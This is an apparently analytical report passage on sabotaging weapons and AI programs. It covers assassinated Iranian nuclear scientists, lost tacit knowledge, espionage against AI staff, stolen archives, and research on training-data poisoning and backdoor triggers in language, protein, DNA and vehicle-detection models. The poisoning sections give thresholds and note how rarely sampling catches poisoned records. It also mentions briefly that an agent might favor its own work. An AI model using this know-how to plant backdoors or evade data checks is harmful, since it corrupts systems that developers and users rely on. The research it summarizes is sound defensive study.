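The Institute makes the most detailed case for lasting damage. It accepts that Iran could manage its earlier losses in the long run, because those attacks were relatively isolated. But in June 2025, Israel killed many of the most experienced people at once, including managers who are hard to replace. Israel also used social media to warn a much larger group of scientists that they would die if they worked on nuclear weapons, offered rewards to informants, and destroyed a copy of the program's archive. According to the Institute, anyone who joins such a project now will have less information to work from and will have to wonder whether a colleague is an informer.

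The Institute also disputes the common claim that knowledge cannot be destroyed. It argues that people can forget or lose knowledge, and that in a program so worried about leaks, probably only a few people knew how all the parts were meant to work together. Garner goes further and expects recovery to take "years, not months". This estimate relies on an Israeli intelligence assessment that possibly fewer than forty people had the combined knowledge needed to make a weapon. Elsewhere, Garner suggests the number was perhaps a dozen.

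The size of that group matters a great deal. An Israeli commander who helped plan the killings told Frontline that Israel first identified roughly 100 scientists and then selected the most valuable. Eleven deaths would be about a tenth of those 100, more than a quarter of a group of under forty, and nearly all of a group of twelve. Outsiders can't check which group size is the right one to use, or whether all eleven scientists belonged to the smaller groups.

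Iranian officials have played down the loss. One said that hundreds of scientists could replace the dead. The head of the Atomic Energy Organization told Frontline that the killings had had "zero impact" and that the dead were university lecturers who did not work for his organization. The killings may have had no effect on enrichment, which his organization runs, but could still have affected weapons research at SPND. The president of Shahid Beheshti University acknowledged that the deaths had left a gap that would take time to fill, although he expected the university to fill it. His account is more credible because Iranian officials have a strong incentive to deny that the attacks worked.

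Independent writers also expect Iran to recover. Jordan and Whitlark note that thousands more scientists may be working in the country. A *Washington Post* reporter told Frontline that Iran had apparently encouraged people for a decade or more to train in theoretical physics and nuclear work. Al Majalla's *Can Israel kill Iran's nuclear know-how?*, a magazine analysis, describes expertise spread across universities, military institutes and the atomic agency. Iran moved surviving scientists and their families to guarded villas, and other people took over their teaching. Scientists linked to SPND also made at least two secret visits to Russian military research institutes in 2024, so Iran might get some of the missing expertise from abroad.

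According to the analysis in Al Majalla, the killings set Iran's program back by years, but not permanently. It cites the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who argued in 1995 that nuclear weapons could be "uninvented" if one generation of designers stopped passing its skills to the next. Iran has not come close to that, because it still has students and experienced scientists who survived.

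Garner and the Al Majalla analysis both describe a delay to Iran's program rather than an end to it. Garner accepts that Iran can rebuild with enough time and outside help, and the Al Majalla analysis accepts that the dead scientists will be hard to replace. They differ more over what comes next. Garner wants continued sabotage, offers to defectors and other pressure to keep Iran from using the time to rebuild, while the Al Majalla analysis concludes that removing the program entirely would take an open and extremely costly war. Garner also warns that Iran could try to make a cruder bomb that depended less on the dead scientists' skills. In that case, their deaths might delay a warhead small enough for a missile much more than they delay Iran's first bomb.

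### Iran's program since the strikes

Public estimates of how far the June 2025 attacks set Iran back range from a few months to many years. *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* (Davenport, 2025) collects several of them. The US Defense Intelligence Agency initially estimated "maybe a few months", the Pentagon later said one to two years, and Israel's atomic energy commission said many years. IAEA head Rafael Grossi expected Iran to be able to resume enrichment within months.

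Grossi's estimate was about enriching uranium, whereas the Israeli commission's was about building a weapon. None of the estimates gives a separate figure for the effect of killing the scientists. Israel's ambassador to France did claim that the killings would set the program back by "quite a number of years", but was speaking for the government that had ordered them.

By March 2026, Frontline and its partners had found no sign of large-scale rebuilding at Iran's three main nuclear sites. Satellite images also showed no sign that Iran had tried to dig out its buried stock of highly enriched uranium or had rebuilt the plant that turned uranium gas into the metal needed for a bomb. An expert on Iran's missiles told Frontline that Iran had rebuilt essentially all the missile production buildings hit in June 2025, although he could not tell whether they contained new machines. Iran could therefore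 make major repairs when it wanted to. It may have left the nuclear sites alone because it feared another attack or was negotiating with the United States, rather than because it lacked people who knew how to run them.

The war of 2026 did further damage and made it even harder to work out how much of the setback came from killing scientists. Press TV's *Iran says attacks cannot destroy nuclear science* (2026), a September report from Iranian state media, quotes an official as saying that Iran will not abandon its nuclear program, which it calls peaceful, despite the attacks on its scientists and facilities. This is evidence of Iran's stated intentions but not of its ability to carry them out.

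### Why the effect is so hard to isolate

Bombing the facilities at the same time hides the effect of the killings, because when a program rebuilds several things in parallel, the slowest one determines the delay. Garner estimates that weaponization takes about a year, whatever happens to enrichment. Suppose the bombing means Iran needs two years to produce enough weapons-grade uranium, and its scientists can work on weaponization during that time. Even if nobody had killed any scientists, Iran would still need two years to build a bomb.

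If Iran first needs a year to train replacements, they finish the weaponization work at the end of the second year, just as the uranium is ready, so the killings cause no delay. If training takes three years, Iran gets the bomb after four, two years later than it would have without the killings. But if Iran could recover its buried uranium and have it ready in six months, even one year of training would delay the bomb by a full year. These numbers are invented, apart from Garner's estimate, but in this example the same deaths could cause a long delay or none, depending on how soon the uranium is ready.

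Secrecy makes it hard to tell which of these cases is closest to the truth. Iran has kept inspectors away from the bombed sites since June 2025. Even before that, inspectors mostly monitored nuclear material and equipment, and could not see who was learning to design a warhead. The governments that know the most either ordered the attacks or suffered them, so they have reasons to exaggerate or deny the damage.

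A fair comparison is also difficult to find, because states choose when to attack. Tobey sees the assassination of scientists as an act of desperation by a government that perceives a threat to its existence and no military or diplomatic way to deal with it. If he is right, attackers tend to strike programs that are advancing quickly. Those programs may keep advancing afterwards, so simply comparing them with programs that nobody attacked would make the killings look useless or even counterproductive.

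Attackers' choice of when to strike can also make killings look more effective than they are. Jordan and Whitlark describe how, in the months before June 2025, Israel had badly weakened Iran's allies and destroyed air defenses around Tehran and near key nuclear sites. That pressure might have slowed Iran's program even if all its scientists had lived.

Studying attacks whose outcome depended partly on luck can avoid some of these problems. *Generate Plots*, a working draft of a study of Iranian research papers, treats the two attacks of 29 November 2010 as a natural experiment. Shahriari died and Abbasi-Davani survived, so comparing later publications in their fields might separate the effect of losing an expert from the effect of the fear that any attack would cause.

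But the two men's fields overlapped heavily. Of the 43 topics the draft assigns to Shahriari's papers, 25 also appear in Abbasi-Davani's. Abbasi-Davani survived but left soon afterwards to run the atomic agency, so the university may have lost much of his time as well. Published papers are also a poor guide to a secret program, because a scientist who moves into weapons work may publish less while contributing more to the program.

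The historian Wellerstein thinks the United States probably would not have had an atomic bomb by August 1945 if Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, three of the Manhattan Project's leading scientists, had died in 1943 or 1944. They held a great deal of unwritten knowledge and kept up the morale of thousands of people. Others could perhaps have replaced them in 1941 or early 1942, and by July 1945 the work was nearly done. The worst time to lose them would have been the summer of 1944, when the project reorganized its main laboratory around a difficult new bomb design. Wellerstein's judgment concerns events that never happened, but if the effect of a killing depends on its timing, a simple average across many killings could mislead.

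Wellerstein also argues that a program's structure matters more than its size. A large program can be fragile if much of the work depends on a few people, while a program in which knowledge is spread evenly can withstand the same losses. Attackers would need to know both the structure and the stage of the work, which are among the most closely guarded facts about a secret program.

The effect of losing researchers from a specialized AI program would be similarly uncertain. It may be smaller than the effect on Iran's nuclear program, because bomb design is secret and few people can practice it legally, while much of machine learning is available in published papers and shared code. Timing could still matter in a similar way. A small team might struggle to replace its leading researcher halfway through development, but once a model has been trained and tested, a navy could keep using it without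 the people who made it.

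## What would an AI program lose if it lost its researchers?

An AI program that loses a researcher loses that person's unwritten knowledge and future work, but keeps the code, data and weights they worked on. The argument that nuclear weapons could be "uninvented" depends on how much of their designers' knowledge is unwritten. That argument is weaker for AI, though it partly holds for a small team working with unusual data.

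### Could the world forget how to build a bomb?

Nuclear weapons could to a large extent be uninvented, despite what most people assume, as MacKenzie and Spinardi argued in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995), because textbooks contain only part of what a bomb designer needs. Explicit knowledge can be put into words or symbols, so a document or file can carry it anywhere. Tacit knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, passes from person to person through practice. If the last people who have it die without teaching anyone, their successors have to repeat something like the original invention.

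In a longer version of the argument, a chapter in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest that the knowledge might disappear after a pause of about two generations. Part of the evidence comes from the Manhattan Project. In 1942, Robert Oppenheimer thought that about six physicists could solve the theoretical problems of designing a bomb. Less than three years later, his laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had expected to be simple.

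The Soviet Union then tried to copy the American bomb. The spy Klaus Fuchs had supplied a sketch, measurements and a detailed description, but the copy still took four years, slightly longer than the original. Some of that time went into producing plutonium in a country devastated by war, so the four years don't reflect only a lack of tacit knowledge. Britain also took longer than the Manhattan Project, even though several British scientists had worked on the American bomb.

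MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of American weapons laboratories. The designers used programs of up to a million lines of code to simulate explosions, but insisted that the programs did not replace human judgment. One considered a prediction "pretty good" if the measured explosive yield came within 25% of it. The United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers, and the number was falling.

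An American experiment provides evidence against this view. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how the Livermore laboratory asked three young physicists, chosen because they knew nothing about nuclear weapons, to design one from public information. They produced a design, though not a working bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves accept that people willing to take shortcuts might build a crude device fairly quickly. Later builders also know that a bomb is possible, and can learn some of the skills from civilian nuclear power. So the case for uninvention is stronger for advanced weapons than for the simplest ones.

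### What AI researchers know but don't write down

Soviet engineers had a good description of the American bomb but still had to build one, whereas copying a finished AI model's weights produces another working model. If all the navy's researchers left, its sonar model would keep working until the sea, the submarines or the hydrophones changed so much that the navy needed a new model.

AI researchers can also relearn lost skills faster, because they can test their ideas quickly and with little compute. Bomb designers depended on nuclear tests to check their judgment, and MacKenzie reports that many of them dreaded working without them. By the rough estimate given earlier, the sonar model trains in minutes, so a new engineer could try hundreds of versions in a week and rediscover much of what the last engineer knew about training it. When a program needs little compute, some of its researchers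 are therefore easier to replace, and its chips are a poor target.

This works less well for a model the size of Evo 2, which would take about four months to train on 512 chips. A beginner's mistake could waste weeks, so the team would depend more on someone who had managed a large training run before.

Experiments also can't recover every kind of knowledge. Retraining the sonar model, for example, won't reveal that an analyst guessed the label on a recording made six years ago. The hardest person to replace in a small specialized program may therefore be the one who knows the recordings, even if someone else is better known in machine learning.

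Much of this knowledge is tacit only because nobody has had time to write it down. A program's leaders can reduce the risk of losing it by keeping good notes and making sure at least two people understand each part of the work. But this gives more people secrets to leak and more documents for a spy to steal.

### What happened when science lost people

To measure what science loses when a scientist leaves, economists need departures unrelated to how well the work was going. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) used sudden deaths in *Superstar Extinction*. From more than 10,000 leading American life scientists, they identified 112 who died unexpectedly between 1979 and 2003 while still active in research. They followed 5,267 of the dead scientists' coauthors and matched nearly all of them with similar researchers whose eminent coauthors had not died. The two groups had published at similar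 rates before the deaths, so a gap that opened afterward was probably due to the deaths.

The coauthors' output, measured in papers weighted by how often other researchers cite the journal, fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover. The drop became statistically clear only after three or four years. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that it took time to use up the dead scientist's last ideas, and that coauthors might not feel the loss until they next applied for a grant. Output fell more among coauthors who worked on topics similar to the scientist's. The coauthors who had written the most papers with the scientist did not do clearly worse than the rest, perhaps because some found new partners.

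On average, these coauthors had last published with the dead scientist about nine years earlier, and only about 12% worked at the same place, so someone halfway through a joint project would probably lose more than 5 to 8%. But the decline set in slowly, which suggests that a team with a clear plan might finish a two-year project using ideas its dead colleague had already shared, and feel the loss mainly in the next one.

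In an open field, newcomers may fill the gap. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) found that when a star scientist died, collaborators published less in the star's field but other scientists published markedly more. A secret navy program can't expect outsiders to fill gaps in its classified work, because they don't know what the gaps are. It could still benefit from their public research on machine learning.

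*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares losing scientists with losing buildings, which is close to the choice a saboteur faces. The Nazi government began dismissing Jewish scientists and political opponents from German universities in 1933, and later did the same in Austria. About 15% of scientists lost their posts. During the Second World War, Allied bombs destroyed buildings at some universities and left others intact. Waldinger could therefore compare departments that suffered each kind of loss with departments that did not.

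Losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by about 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely output varied), while losing 10% of its buildings lowered it by about 0.05. Waldinger's summary, *Invest in brains, not buildings, to raise scientific output and impact* (2012), reports that the bombed departments had recovered by 1961, while those that lost scientists were still behind almost 50 years after the dismissals. Losing outstanding scientists did the most harm. Waldinger also cautions that science now relies much more on expensive equipment, so the comparison might be different today.

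Ganguli and Waldinger (2023), in *War and Science in Ukraine*, find that Ukrainian research output has fallen since the war began mainly because of the loss of people. Wellerstein, drawing on the history of nuclear programs, judged that removing people probably disrupts a large scientific project more than blowing up its facilities.

This evidence suggests that people are harder to replace than buildings, but it mostly covers what whole departments or fields publish over many years, while a saboteur cares about whether one project will be late. Averages are also a poor guide to a team of thirty, where a 10% loss means three people. If the team has eight programmers and loses three, the other five can probably cover for them, but the work might stop if the three it loses are the only people who understand the recordings. Machines can also now do much of an AI team's work, which was not true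 of most of the German departments' work.

### Can AI agents take over the work?

By late 2026, AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, were writing most of the code at the leading AI companies and doing a growing share of their research. A sonar team that lost a programmer could give agents much of that programmer's work the same day. Using agents may also mean that less of the team's knowledge is held only in people's heads, because the team has to write down its instructions and can keep a record of what the agents tried.

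The earlier formula for software progress, labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, gives a rough estimate of the effect. Suppose a team has 20 researchers and agents that do the work of another 80. If ten researchers leave, the team's total labor drops from 100 to 90, and it progresses at about 94% of its former speed. Without agents, the same loss would halve its labor and cut its speed to about 68%.

But the agents need chips too. If the team runs its agents and experiments on the same chips, losing half the chips also halves the agents' labor. The team's speed then drops to about 55%, compared with 73% for a team without agents. So a program that relies on agents depends less on each person and more on compute, which makes hardware a better target than it was before. The team could avoid most of this loss by borrowing chips, as a small program often can. A secret program may not be able to rent agents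 over the internet, because it may not be allowed to send its data to an outside company.

The numbers in this example are invented, and the formula assumes that any unit of labor can replace any other. That assumption is weakest for a lead researcher, whose job includes choosing what to try next and noticing when a result that looks good is wrong. Agents might reuse existing ideas or settle for their first attempts. An agent that favored its own work would also be a poor judge of whether a sonar detector it had built was ready for use.

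On a sonar project, however, agents could check many of their ideas by running the code. Even a flawed substitute might be good enough for a team that would otherwise have nobody.

For now, AI agents can probably replace much of a programmer's work but less of a lead researcher's. They can't supply undocumented facts about old recordings. This could change quickly as models improve, and by the time a state carried out a plan to remove a researcher, agents might be able to do that person's job.

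### Hiring people away and keeping them at home

A state can take a rival's researchers without hurting the researchers. *The Battle for Brilliant Minds* (Rehman, 2025) describes how the United States brought over more than 1,600 German technologists after the Second World War in Operation Paperclip, who then played a leading role in its rocket and space programs. The Soviet Union took many of its German specialists by force, putting about 3,000 people with their families on trains heading east.

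Governments have also driven talent away. In 1955, the United States expelled Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist it had falsely accused of espionage. He returned to China and founded its missile and space programs. Over 100,000 information technology specialists are estimated to have left Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The Biden administration proposed easing visa rules for Russians with advanced degrees in fields including AI, but most of those who left settled in Central Asia or countries such as Georgia and Armenia, largely because Europe and the United States would not give them visas. Russia has since drawn many back with cheap mortgages and exemptions from the draft. So even a large loss of talent may be temporary if rival countries don't offer the people who leave a better place to live.

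Recruitment would probably work less well against a secret military program, whose staff may be patriotic, closely watched or forbidden to leave. But hiring one person who understood the recordings could cause much of the damage that an attack would, with less risk of retaliation.

States can respond by restricting travel. In early 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. The authorities reportedly feared that the travelers might reveal secrets or be detained by the United States as bargaining chips. The US Atomic Energy Commission had similar worries in 1951, when the physicist Niels Bohr held a conference in Copenhagen. Wellerstein found that nearly two dozen people cleared for nuclear secrets were invited. The commission decided to ask the State Department to stop them if too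 many, or anyone too important, tried to go, but it apparently never had to.

Such limits protect knowledge by making it harder for researchers to learn from others. A sonar team that can't attend conferences can still read papers, but it misses the informal conversations where people explain what failed.

A rival can also impose its own limits by refusing visas, but these affect only people who want to come. Frazier (2025), in *Is It Time for an AI Expert Protection Program?*, cites a finding that about a quarter of the roughly 200 researchers behind the Chinese company DeepSeek had spent time at American academic institutions. Frazier suggests that stopping these 50 or so from going home could have delayed the company's work, but does not endorse the idea. The other 150 or so had not spent time at such institutions, and holding people against their will would also have discouraged other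 foreign researchers from coming.

Sanctions are even less effective at removing people. They can cut a researcher off from foreign jobs, payments and collaborators, but the researcher stays in the program and may have fewer reasons to leave. Sanctions might work better as a warning to students who have not yet chosen a career.

### Espionage against AI staff in 2026

Several cases in 2026 show that people are trying to reach AI experts, though none of the reported aims included killing or abducting anyone. In November, US prosecutors charged a Russian national with acting as an agent of Moscow and stalking employees of a defense technology company. *Russian charged with spying on Palantir employees for Moscow* (Martin, 2026) identifies the company as Palantir, whose software Ukraine uses in its war with Russia. According to court documents, his handlers gave him profiles of employees that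 included their home addresses, relatives and "strengths and weaknesses." He allegedly followed one woman for nearly 30 miles until she sought help from a police patrol.

The filings do not say whether the operation obtained any employee data. Profiles like these could help a state recruit, blackmail or attack someone, and outsiders usually can't tell which it intends. Employees who learn that strangers have their home addresses may reasonably fear being attacked.

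In October, prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with illegal interception, alleging that the engineer planted a listening device in a conference room used by the company's executives. According to ABC News' *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug* (2026), the FBI's director alleged that the engineer wanted to capture information about superintelligence. The engineer is not charged with spying for a government and did not enter a plea at a first court appearance. OpenAI said it had no sign that the engineer had improperly accessed its weights or source code.

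Hackers have also sent emails in the names of real AI insiders, including an Anthropic employee and a former White House official (Stan, 2026, *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*). The security firm Proofpoint linked the hackers to China, which has repeatedly denied US hacking allegations. The hackers approached fewer than ten people, all AI policy specialists, and Proofpoint concluded that they wanted to learn how the United States makes policy, not to steal technology.

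These cases are mainly evidence of spying. A state that wanted to sabotage a program might prefer to leave its contact in place, because an insider can damage the work directly, as one did at ByteDance. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that Anthropic warned investors in its stock market filing that people have applied for jobs under false identities, and that foreign states and competitors could pressure employees after they join.

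### Protecting researchers

AI companies have begun to guard against such threats. Constantin, citing the *Financial Times*, describes restricted areas at OpenAI and a building at Meta that even senior vice presidents can't enter without approval. Anthropic has hired people from the US intelligence community to watch for risks among its staff. These measures mainly protect secrets at work and do little to protect an engineer at home or on a trip abroad.

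Frazier therefore proposes that the United States consider a program to protect AI experts. One version would resemble witness protection, with guards and perhaps a move to a safer city, though few researchers would accept a new name. It would have to be voluntary, since the Constitution limits the government's power to restrict where people go. The government could instead subsidize companies' security for their staff, or set up a channel for staff to report threats and planned foreign travel to agencies such as the FBI.

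Witness protection costs a little over $80,000 a year per person, and Frazier expects guarding people who remain publicly known to cost more. At $80,000 each, protecting a team of thirty would cost about $2.4 million a year, well below the $16 million to $22 million estimated earlier for a set of 512 chips. A country could easily afford this for one important program, but not for everyone who works on AI.

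Choosing whom to protect also creates a risk, because a foreign spy who obtained a list of protected experts would learn who mattered most. Frazier notes that moving them to the same city could also make them easier to find. During the Manhattan Project, General Leslie Groves assigned guards to only about half a dozen scientists. Wellerstein recounts that one of them, Enrico Fermi, was not to walk alone in the evening or drive to an outlying laboratory without an escort.

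Researchers might also distrust a government that knows their movements and contacts. Frazier gives the example of Nikolai Vavilov, a leading Soviet geneticist. The Soviet government opened a file on him in 1929 and seized him in 1940, after which he was never seen in public again.

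## What do theft, destruction and corruption of training data achieve?

In the sonar example, the recordings may be the hardest input to replace, so a rival may have more reason to attack them than the chips. The navy's loss would depend on whether the rival copied, destroyed or corrupted the recordings.

### What Israel gained from Iran's nuclear archive

The best-documented theft of weapons research data took place in Tehran in January 2018, when Mossad agents broke into a warehouse and took part of Iran's nuclear archive. The news agency JNS quotes a source who said the material weighed half a ton. *The Iran Nuclear Archive* (Arnold, Bunn and colleagues, 2019) describes 55,000 pages and another 55,000 files on CDs. The researchers examined samples of this material in Israel a year after the theft. Al Majalla calls it Iran's entire archive, but Harvard's Belfer Center, where the researchers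 were based, says it was only 20% of what Iran had stored in the warehouse.

Israel apparently took the originals. The Forward reported that when Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu presented exact copies on television that April, he said the originals were "in a very safe place". So the raid deprived Iran of some documents, but this probably didn't delay any current work, because the raid left most of the archive behind and Iran had already put these papers into storage.

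Israel gained information and evidence. According to JNS, the documents named several secret nuclear sites that Israel had not known about. Arnold and colleagues concluded that Iran had decided in the late 1990s to build nuclear weapons and test one underground, had got further than outsiders realized, and had received help from many foreign scientists.

The Harvard team had to rely heavily on its hosts. *NTI Seminar*, Kindler's account of a talk by two team members, notes that the team mostly saw copies, read them in Israeli translations and brought no experts in authenticating documents. The team still judged the archive genuine, partly because it matched what they already knew. They also learned that Iran had compiled it around the time of the 2015 nuclear agreement, and inferred that Iran might be able to restart its program more easily than people had thought. The theft revealed this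 but did little to reduce Iran's ability to restart the program.

Stolen data can also help a rival catch up. In July 2020, Britain, the United States and Canada accused hackers tied to Russian intelligence of trying to steal research on COVID-19 vaccines. Russia denied it. The three governments did not allege any damage, and Britain approved its first vaccine less than five months later. Because they alleged only attempted theft, the case doesn't show how much the data would have helped a thief.

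A thief would get less from the navy's recordings than the navy does, because the thief would lack the notes and the people who could explain them. But if the thief worked for the country that owned the submarines, that country would learn which boats the navy had recorded and how clearly. It could then change how those boats sound or where they go. The recordings would gradually become out of date, so copying the data would eventually do some of the harm of destroying it.

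A break-in also takes up the navy's time, even if the intruder only read the files, because the navy has to check that none of them were changed.

### Destroying data that has no copy

In June 2025, Israel attacked what remained of the archive. The IDF announced on 15 June that it had struck SPND's headquarters and other places where it said Iran had hidden the archive. The Institute for Science and International Security reports that Israel destroyed a copy in a basement, apparently at SPND's headquarters. Al Majalla writes only that the building "may have included" a copy.

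Even if the Institute is right, Iran may not have lost the information. It still had a copy seven years after the raid, and the IDF's statement refers to more than one hiding place. Outsiders don't know whether another copy survived. The attack would matter most if no copy survived, because Israel also killed many of the people who could have rewritten the documents from memory.

Copies protect data only if one attack can't reach them all. Suppose the navy has three copies of its recordings, and an attacker has an even chance of destroying each one. If the three attempts are independent, the attacker has a one in eight chance of destroying all three. If one administrator's account can erase all three, the chance rises to one in two. A disconnected copy in another building can protect the navy better than several copies on the same network.

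When no copy survives, the delay depends on where the data came from. Many biology programs use public databases. *Poisoning the Genome* (Koilakos, Mouratidis and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) drew on a public collection of about 1.3 trillion DNA bases. Stored at one byte per base, that collection would take about three hours to download again over a one-gigabit connection. A program that had cleaned and labeled such data would also have to redo that work, which could take much longer.

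Laboratory measurements are harder to replace, though researchers can usually repeat them. Koilakos and colleagues also used measurements of how 3,644 small changes to BRCA1 affect the function of this gene, which is linked to breast and ovarian cancer. A laboratory that lost such results could measure the changes again if it still had its materials, methods and people who knew how to use them.

Losing a small amount of training data could delay a program for longer than losing its chips, because some data, such as sonar recordings, captures events that nobody can repeat. In a hypothetical case, a foreign submarine passes a navy's hydrophones three times a year, and each pass gives one usable recording. Replacing 30 lost recordings would take ten years, and the submarine's owner may have refitted or retired it by then.

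Destroying training data does the most damage before the first good model is finished, because a trained model retains some of what was in its data. If the navy loses its recordings after training, it can keep using the detector and can even use it to suggest labels for new recordings, but it can't retrain from the originals or check the old labels. But a rival is least likely to know which data matter before that first model is finished.

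### How poisoning works

Wrong labels pull a model's weights in the wrong direction during training, but the correct examples usually outweigh them if the errors are scattered. When the errors share an unusual feature, few correct examples contradict them, so the model can learn to give the wrong answer when that feature is present and still do well on everything else. Security researchers call this hidden response a backdoor, and the feature that sets it off a trigger.

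*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (Khan and Abusaqer, 2026) compared the two kinds of error in three simple models trained on 8,000 small images of handwritten digits or clothing. Randomly mislabeling 20% of the images reduced one model's accuracy on digits from 90% to 83%, a drop its developers would probably notice, but a model built from many decision trees lost less than one percentage point. The backdoors worked at least 96% of the time in every test, while accuracy on normal digits never fell by much more than one point. However, Khan and Abusaqer poisoned at least 5% of the data and used a visible mark as the trigger, so anyone looking through the training images could have found it.

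The BRCA1 dataset is small, but a model trained on it tolerated many scattered errors. Koilakos and colleagues trained the model to tell harmful changes from harmless ones and then reversed some of the labels in one region of the gene. They scored the model by how often it ranked a harmful change above a harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. Reversing 10% of that region's labels, about 174 of them, lowered the model's score there from 0.85 to 0.83. The score was still 0.73 with 60% reversed, and it fell below 0.5 only when more than 80% were wrong.

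But the researchers had kept the correct labels and used them for testing. A team whose test labels came from the same corrupted database would have had no reliable labels to check against. A single score averaged across regions could also have hidden the problem, because the model still did fairly well on another region where the labels were unchanged.

### The 250-document result

The best-known evidence that poisoning takes very little data comes from language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text so that a trigger phrase would make the model produce gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models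 were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents mattered much more than their percentage of the training data. They saw the same pattern when they adapted finished models to new tasks using between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples. Researchers had often assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

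The experiments covered only a few simple behaviors, such as producing gibberish or switching from English to German. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. The experiments did not cover whether backdoors planted in the original training would survive the later training that turns a model into a chatbot.

Even smaller shares of false text may do harm without any trigger. Koilakos and colleagues summarize research on medical language models in which Alber and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of the training tokens with false text. The resulting models repeated clinical errors more often, but standard benchmarks did not distinguish them from clean models.

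### Experiments on proteins, DNA and military images

The number of records needed has varied much more in specialized models. In *Poisoning the corpora of protein design systems during pre-training and retrieval*, Koilakos, Provatas and colleagues (2026) trained two kinds of protein model on six million public protein records. All 24 poisoned models ended up giving the planted response at least 94% of the time when the trigger was present, and otherwise behaved almost exactly like clean models.

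When poisoned records made up a steady 1% of the protein data, the backdoors took thousands of records to work most of the time. When the share rose gradually from almost nothing, 200 to 1,000 were enough. The researchers attribute part of the difference to how much the models had already learned from ordinary proteins. With the gradual rise, the models were about 13% of the way through training when they reached 200 poisoned records. At the steady rate, they had reached 5,000 by about 4% of the way through. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a smaller share is more effective, and the researchers warn against treating their numbers as universal thresholds.

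*Poisoning the Genome* tested backdoors in two models trained on DNA. None worked until poisoned sequences made up about 0.35% of the data the model had been trained on. One trigger never worked in one of the models, even at 2%, because natural DNA containing part of the trigger vastly outnumbered the poisoned examples. Koilakos and colleagues added the poison on a schedule that favored the attacker, so an attacker who can't control the schedule might need more.

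The closest experiment to the navy's case involves cameras. For *AutoDetect* (2025), Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organization, used 1,456 images of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. They took detectors already trained on ordinary pictures and adapted them to these vehicles, using some images with a small colored patch and a false label. With 40% of the images poisoned, the patch produced the attacker's chosen answer 35 to 52% of the time. But the detectors' score on clean images fell from about 95% to between 62 and 77%, which their developers would almost certainly have noticed. The detectors also gave the false answer for many images with no patch, which suggests that the wrong labels had made them worse at recognizing vehicles in general.

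The table compares the amounts of poison in four of these experiments.

| Model | Poisoned records | Share of training data | How often the backdoor worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest language model (Souly and colleagues) | 250 | 0.00016% | Reliably |
| Protein models, steady rate (Koilakos and colleagues) | 5,000 to 12,500 | 1% | More than half the time |
| Evo 2, adapted to new DNA data (Koilakos and colleagues) | 1,720 | 3.4% | 76% |
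| Vehicle detector (Liezenga and colleagues) | Under 300 | 20% | 10% or less |

The vehicle detector may have been trained on about as many poisoned records as Souly's language models, yet its backdoor mostly failed. One likely reason is that a poisoned document teaches a language model much more than a mislabeled picture of a truck teaches a detector. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 420,000, and a language model learns from every token it has to predict. The tasks, models and triggers also differed, so the table can't show which difference mattered most.

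All of these are laboratory experiments, and none used sonar. None documents a state poisoning a rival's data, although *Poisoning the Genome* warns that states might have a motive to do so.

### Small datasets are harder to poison unnoticed

If 250 records were enough to poison a specialized model, they would still be a much larger share of its data than of a large language model's. In a dataset of 100,000 records, they would make up 0.25%, and a random sample of 1,000 records would have about a 92% chance of including at least one. The largest language model's training text would amount to about 155 million documents of the same average length as the poisoned ones, and a random sample of 1,000 would have only about a 0.16% chance of including one of the 250.

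Checking a sample of the data exposes a poisoned record only if the checker can tell that it is wrong. People can often tell with a photograph and sometimes with a sonar recording, and one operator could listen to 100,000 five-second clips in about 139 hours. Nobody can tell by reading a protein sequence whether someone has tampered with it, and natural proteins vary so much that an odd one isn't necessarily suspicious.

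In very small datasets, a few records matter. One of the ship-noise experiments described earlier had 32 tugboat examples for training, so mislabeling three would corrupt over 9% of them. The BRCA1 result suggests that a model might tolerate a few scattered errors. But if the navy had only three recordings of a particular submarine and all three were mislabeled, the model would have no correct examples of that submarine to learn from.

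An attacker also needs access to the training data. Anyone can put text on the public web, where developers collect it for language models. Scientists around the world submit sequences to the public databases used to train many biology models, so poisoned data in one of them would also reach everyone else who trained on it. The navy's archive is closed, so a rival would have to recruit an insider or break into the network to change it.

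A rival controls some of what the hydrophones record, though. Liezenga and colleagues point out that a rival could put patches on vehicles it expected a camera to record, and a submarine's crew could similarly make misleading sounds. The rival can't label the recordings, so it would depend on the navy's analysts misidentifying them.

### Poisoned reference databases

Some tools also look up records each time someone uses them, so false records can mislead them without being in their training data. In their second experiment, Koilakos and colleagues tested a protein-design tool that takes a request in ordinary language, finds the 16 closest matches among 712,248 records and builds a protein partly from fragments of them. They added a record matched to each request, and the tool retrieved it for 58% of requests in the database's standard wording and 97% of those in ordinary language.

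When the tool picked up the false record, it changed its design about 62% of the time, and roughly a fifth of the designs contained the planted segment. These results are for an attacker who knew each request in advance. Without that knowledge, the researchers had to add 1,500 general-purpose records to affect 60% of the ordinary-language requests and 14% of the others. They used a harmless segment and never made any of the proteins.

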